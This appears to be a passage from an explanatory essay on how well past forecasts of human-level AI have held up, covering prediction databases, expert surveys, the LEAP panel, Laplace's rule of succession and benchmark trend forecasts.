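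However, Acemoglu's forecast runs until 2034, and he based his estimate of the share of tasks affected on studies of the systems available by 2023. If later systems can do many more tasks, he will have made the mistake that Turing described. A slow economic effect also would not show that strong AI is far off. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will adapt at their own pace.

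In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that deep learning was best suited to jobs where rough answers would do. The title was wrong, since GPT-4 appeared a year later and models have improved greatly since. But his complaint about reliability still has some force, because even the best models of November 2026 did noticeably worse on easy questions when they had to be right every time.

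Pessimistic forecasts about robots have held up better than those about language. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that robot hands with real dexterity would not be generally available before 2030, and that forecast is still open.

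## Why have forecasts in both directions been unreliable?

Both optimists and pessimists have included people who knew the field well. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined how much such knowledge helps, using a database of 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster had given a range.

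Forecasts often differed by fifty years, so many of them must be wrong by decades no matter when strong AI arrives. A little over a third gave a date for human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, and the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 forecasts that they took to be by experts with 33 by non-experts. The 16-to-25-year range contained 34% of the expert forecasts and 39% of the non-expert ones. They concluded that experts added nothing of value on this subject.

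### The spreadsheet error

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column was one of eight that recorded how people had arrived at their forecasts. An entry in that column seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala apparently read the column as a list of experts, and they agree that this finding rests on an error.

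The mix-up put some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, in both the expert and non-expert groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article on Shakey, counted as an expert. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the false result in their 2014 paper on famous predictions.

Armstrong later sorted an edited version of the data by the forecasters' backgrounds.

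| Forecasters | Expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The percentages are rough because each group contains few forecasts, but the groups clearly differ. We can't use this difference to judge which group was more accurate, because every forecast whose date had passed was wrong.

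The correction does not affect two of the original findings, the wide disagreement and the cluster around 20 years, because neither depended on the misread column. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) calls the evidence for a cluster weak and reports little sign that a bias produced it. A forecast's resemblance to failed ones is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. If strong AI arrives in 2045, people who said in 2025 that it was 20 years away will have been right, even though their forecasts looked just like the ones that failed.

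### Within the forecaster's lifetime

Some people suspect that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, stated this suspicion as a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would move their minds into computers. The dates reportedly matched the years the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

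If the Maes-Garreau law held for AI, people would predict its arrival near the end of their own lives, so a 30-year-old would expect it in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about 10. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala found that only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Wishful thinking may still affect predictions about mind uploading, which could save the predictor's life more directly than human-level AI would.

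### What misled both sides

Psychologists have found that experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback daily, but someone who forecasts strong AI gets one result, perhaps decades later. Shorter-term forecasts are easier to correct than a forecast for 2050, which nobody can yet check against the outcome. Todd (2026) gives an example from his own record in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. He identified two mistakes in his reasoning, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

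Forecasters also mean different things by "human-level AI". AI Impacts gives the example of two AI researchers who answered an interviewer's question about it. Pei Wang took it to mean a machine that works on roughly the same principles as a human mind, even if its abilities differ. Nils Nilsson instead considered when AI would be able to do about 80% of human jobs. Because they were predicting different events, an average of their dates would not be a forecast of either one.

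This fault persists. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report* for 2026 with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that the report gives no definition to score it by. Benaich scores his forecasts each year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Pessimists who say that machines will never "really" understand also seldom describe what would prove them wrong.

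Another mistake is to treat an early success as proof that little work remains. Muehlhauser found the term "first-step fallacy" for this in a 1982 *Fortune* article. He also quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, found the field growing explosively, and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. A few years later the problems looked harder, and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". Early programs often worked only because their problems were small enough to avoid the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. Dreyfus made the opposite mistake when he took the failures of early programs as evidence of what digital computers could never do.

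People also misjudge which tasks are hard. In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers do well at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines is called Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution has been improving them for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people find it difficult.

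Early optimists saw a program prove theorems, which few people can do, and underestimated how hard it would be to make a machine recognise a cup. More recently, AI researchers made the reverse mistake about mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fold laundry within ten years. But they thought a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, would take 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, three years after the survey.

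Moravec's paradox is only a rough guide, because what is easy for a machine depends on how people build it. Hand-written rules work well for tasks that people can spell out, while neural networks do well where they have plenty of examples to learn from or where a computer can check the answers. That is why machines can now recognise cups and hold conversations.

Changes of method are especially hard to forecast. Claude Shannon warned in 1963, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that people end up "predicting faster railroad trains" and overlook aeroplanes. He thought forecasts were usually too cautious for this reason, and because people extend progress in a straight line when it tends to grow exponentially. But a new method can also take much longer to arrive than anyone hopes. John McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first,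 and guessed it would take from five to 500 years.

Armstrong and Sotala make a similar distinction between "grind", which takes money and hard work, and insight. People can estimate grind fairly well, but nobody knows when an insight will come. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They wrote in 2012 that its age hinted that it was probably not about to be solved, which was a sensible guess about human mathematicians. The proof came 14 years later, by a method that few forecasters in 2012 would have considered.

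Finally, the forecasts we read are not a fair sample of what people think. Someone who expects AGI in 300 years is unlikely to make a career of building it, and a forecast of something exciting next decade is more likely to get published. In 2015 AI Impacts estimated that choosing forecasters from an optimistic group makes the median date about two decades earlier, and that using public statements instead of surveys makes it less than a decade earlier. Sceptics who gave no date are also missing from the data. In an earlier blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong noted that many people in the early days of computing called AI impossible. His graphs leave them out, so early opinion looks more optimistic than it was.

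### 2047 or 2116?

A survey avoids some of these problems by asking everyone the same question. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Only 15% of those invited took part, but the team looked for signs that this had skewed the results and found none large enough to matter much.

Some participants estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

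Grace and colleagues do not know why. The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the one about occupations did not. People who answered the question about occupations had also just considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps thinking about specific jobs, such as surgery, makes full automation seem further away.

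The forecasts also depended on the format of the answer. Some people gave the number of years until the chance of success reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. This difference is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey. ChatGPT came out between those rounds, and the combined date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

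That shift was abrupt. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when some of the 2016 participants answered again in 2019, a year before OpenAI released GPT-3, their combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, in which the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range probably summarizes the researchers' beliefs better than either 2047 or 2116.

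### Newer panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts and superforecasters repeatedly since 2025. It defines AGI more precisely than most surveys do. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition demands more skill than strong AI, since a capable adult need not be in the top tenth of any profession, but it leaves out physical work.

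The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is less than even. They gave it an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it did, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2065 is therefore about 60%, and an even chance falls between the two dates, at around 2057. This is approximate, because the medians come from separate answers.

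Even careful forecasters can misdescribe their results. LEAP asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose that scenario and still be sure that the majority would choose another. A critic noted in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the institute corrected the wording.

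Experts have also struggled to forecast much narrower questions. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, roughly four years later than in the 2023 survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. That forecast was closer, but the Riemann proof came within about a year.

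### What seventy years of failure is worth

The failure of past optimistic forecasts is not by itself a good reason to add a few decades to new ones, because the record of forecasts about strong AI is bound to be one-sided. Until strong AI arrives, a forecast that it will exist by some date can only fail or remain open, while a forecast that it will not exist before 2100 cannot fail. Every optimistic forecast whose date has passed would have failed even if strong AI were going to arrive next month.

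Narrower milestones allow a fairer comparison because forecasts of them can prove either too early or too late. Todd finds that over the 18 months to October 2026 almost everyone underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Adding two decades to everyone's forecasts would have made most of these errors worse. The record supports widening the range of dates, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended, more than it supports moving all of them later.

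The length of the wait is still some evidence about when strong AI will arrive. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession to estimate a probability from a run of past results. If strong AI has the same unknown chance of arriving in any year, and every value of that chance is equally plausible at the start, then after *n* years without success the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2).

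Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, people have been trying for 70 years. The chance of failing again in the next year is 71/72. If they fail, the chance of failing the following year is 72/73, and so on up to 80/81 for the tenth year. These ten fractions multiply to 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

In 1966, after only ten years of attempts, the same rule would have given a 10/21, or 48%, chance of success in the following decade. By this rule, the early optimists' forecasts were reasonable, even though they turned out to be wrong.

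The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting from 2012, when neural networks became the main method for image recognition, gives only 14 years of failure and a chance of 10/25, or 40%. If we count research effort instead of years, and the next decade will contain as much effort as the previous 70 years combined, the chance is 70/141, or about 50%. According to Grace and colleagues, a published model that develops this kind of reasoning, based on "semi-informative priors", gives a median date after 2100.

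The simple rule also ignores everything except how long people have tried. It would give the same 12% if the most capable machine in 2026 were still ELIZA. In November 2025 it would have given the Riemann hypothesis, then 166 years old, a 1 in 168 chance of being proved within a year. Someone who had seen AI scores on FrontierMath rise from 2% to about 40% that year had good reason to estimate a higher chance.

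Bayes' theorem shows how much difference such evidence can make. A chance of 10/81 that strong AI will arrive within ten years means odds of 10 to 71. Suppose machines as capable as today's are three times as likely to exist if strong AI is that close as if it is further off. The odds then become 30 to 71, a chance of about 30%. If such machines are ten times as likely, the odds become 100 to 71, a chance of about 58%. Today's optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about this multiplier, which nobody can measure because strong AI has never arrived before. The 70 years of failure would settle the matter only if the multiplier were close to one.

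### Do trend forecasts do better?

Many forecasters now start from measured trends, such as benchmark scores or METR's time horizons. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended explicit models over unaided judgement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines how well 421 people forecast what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
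|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, given how far the scores moved in a year. The same people did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

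Trend forecasts avoid two of the old faults, because their targets are precise and forecasters soon find out how they did. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts predicted the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that any model would reach by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the predicted rise had already happened, with more than seven months of the year left.

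The trends themselves can change. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and those forecasts turned out to be too low. A forecaster who expects today's pace to continue could aim too high if progress slows.

A trend can also predict a date for strong AI only if the remaining work requires steady effort rather than new insights, and forecasters disagree about whether it does. Grace and colleagues list one model that compares AI with biological brains and has a median date of 2052. A model based on how many insights are still missing has a median date after 3000.

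Forecasting next year's benchmark scores well doesn't show who is right about strong AI. Half of the people in Epoch AI's study expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. They forecast the 2025 scores about as well as those who expected this later, and the slight difference could easily have been chance.
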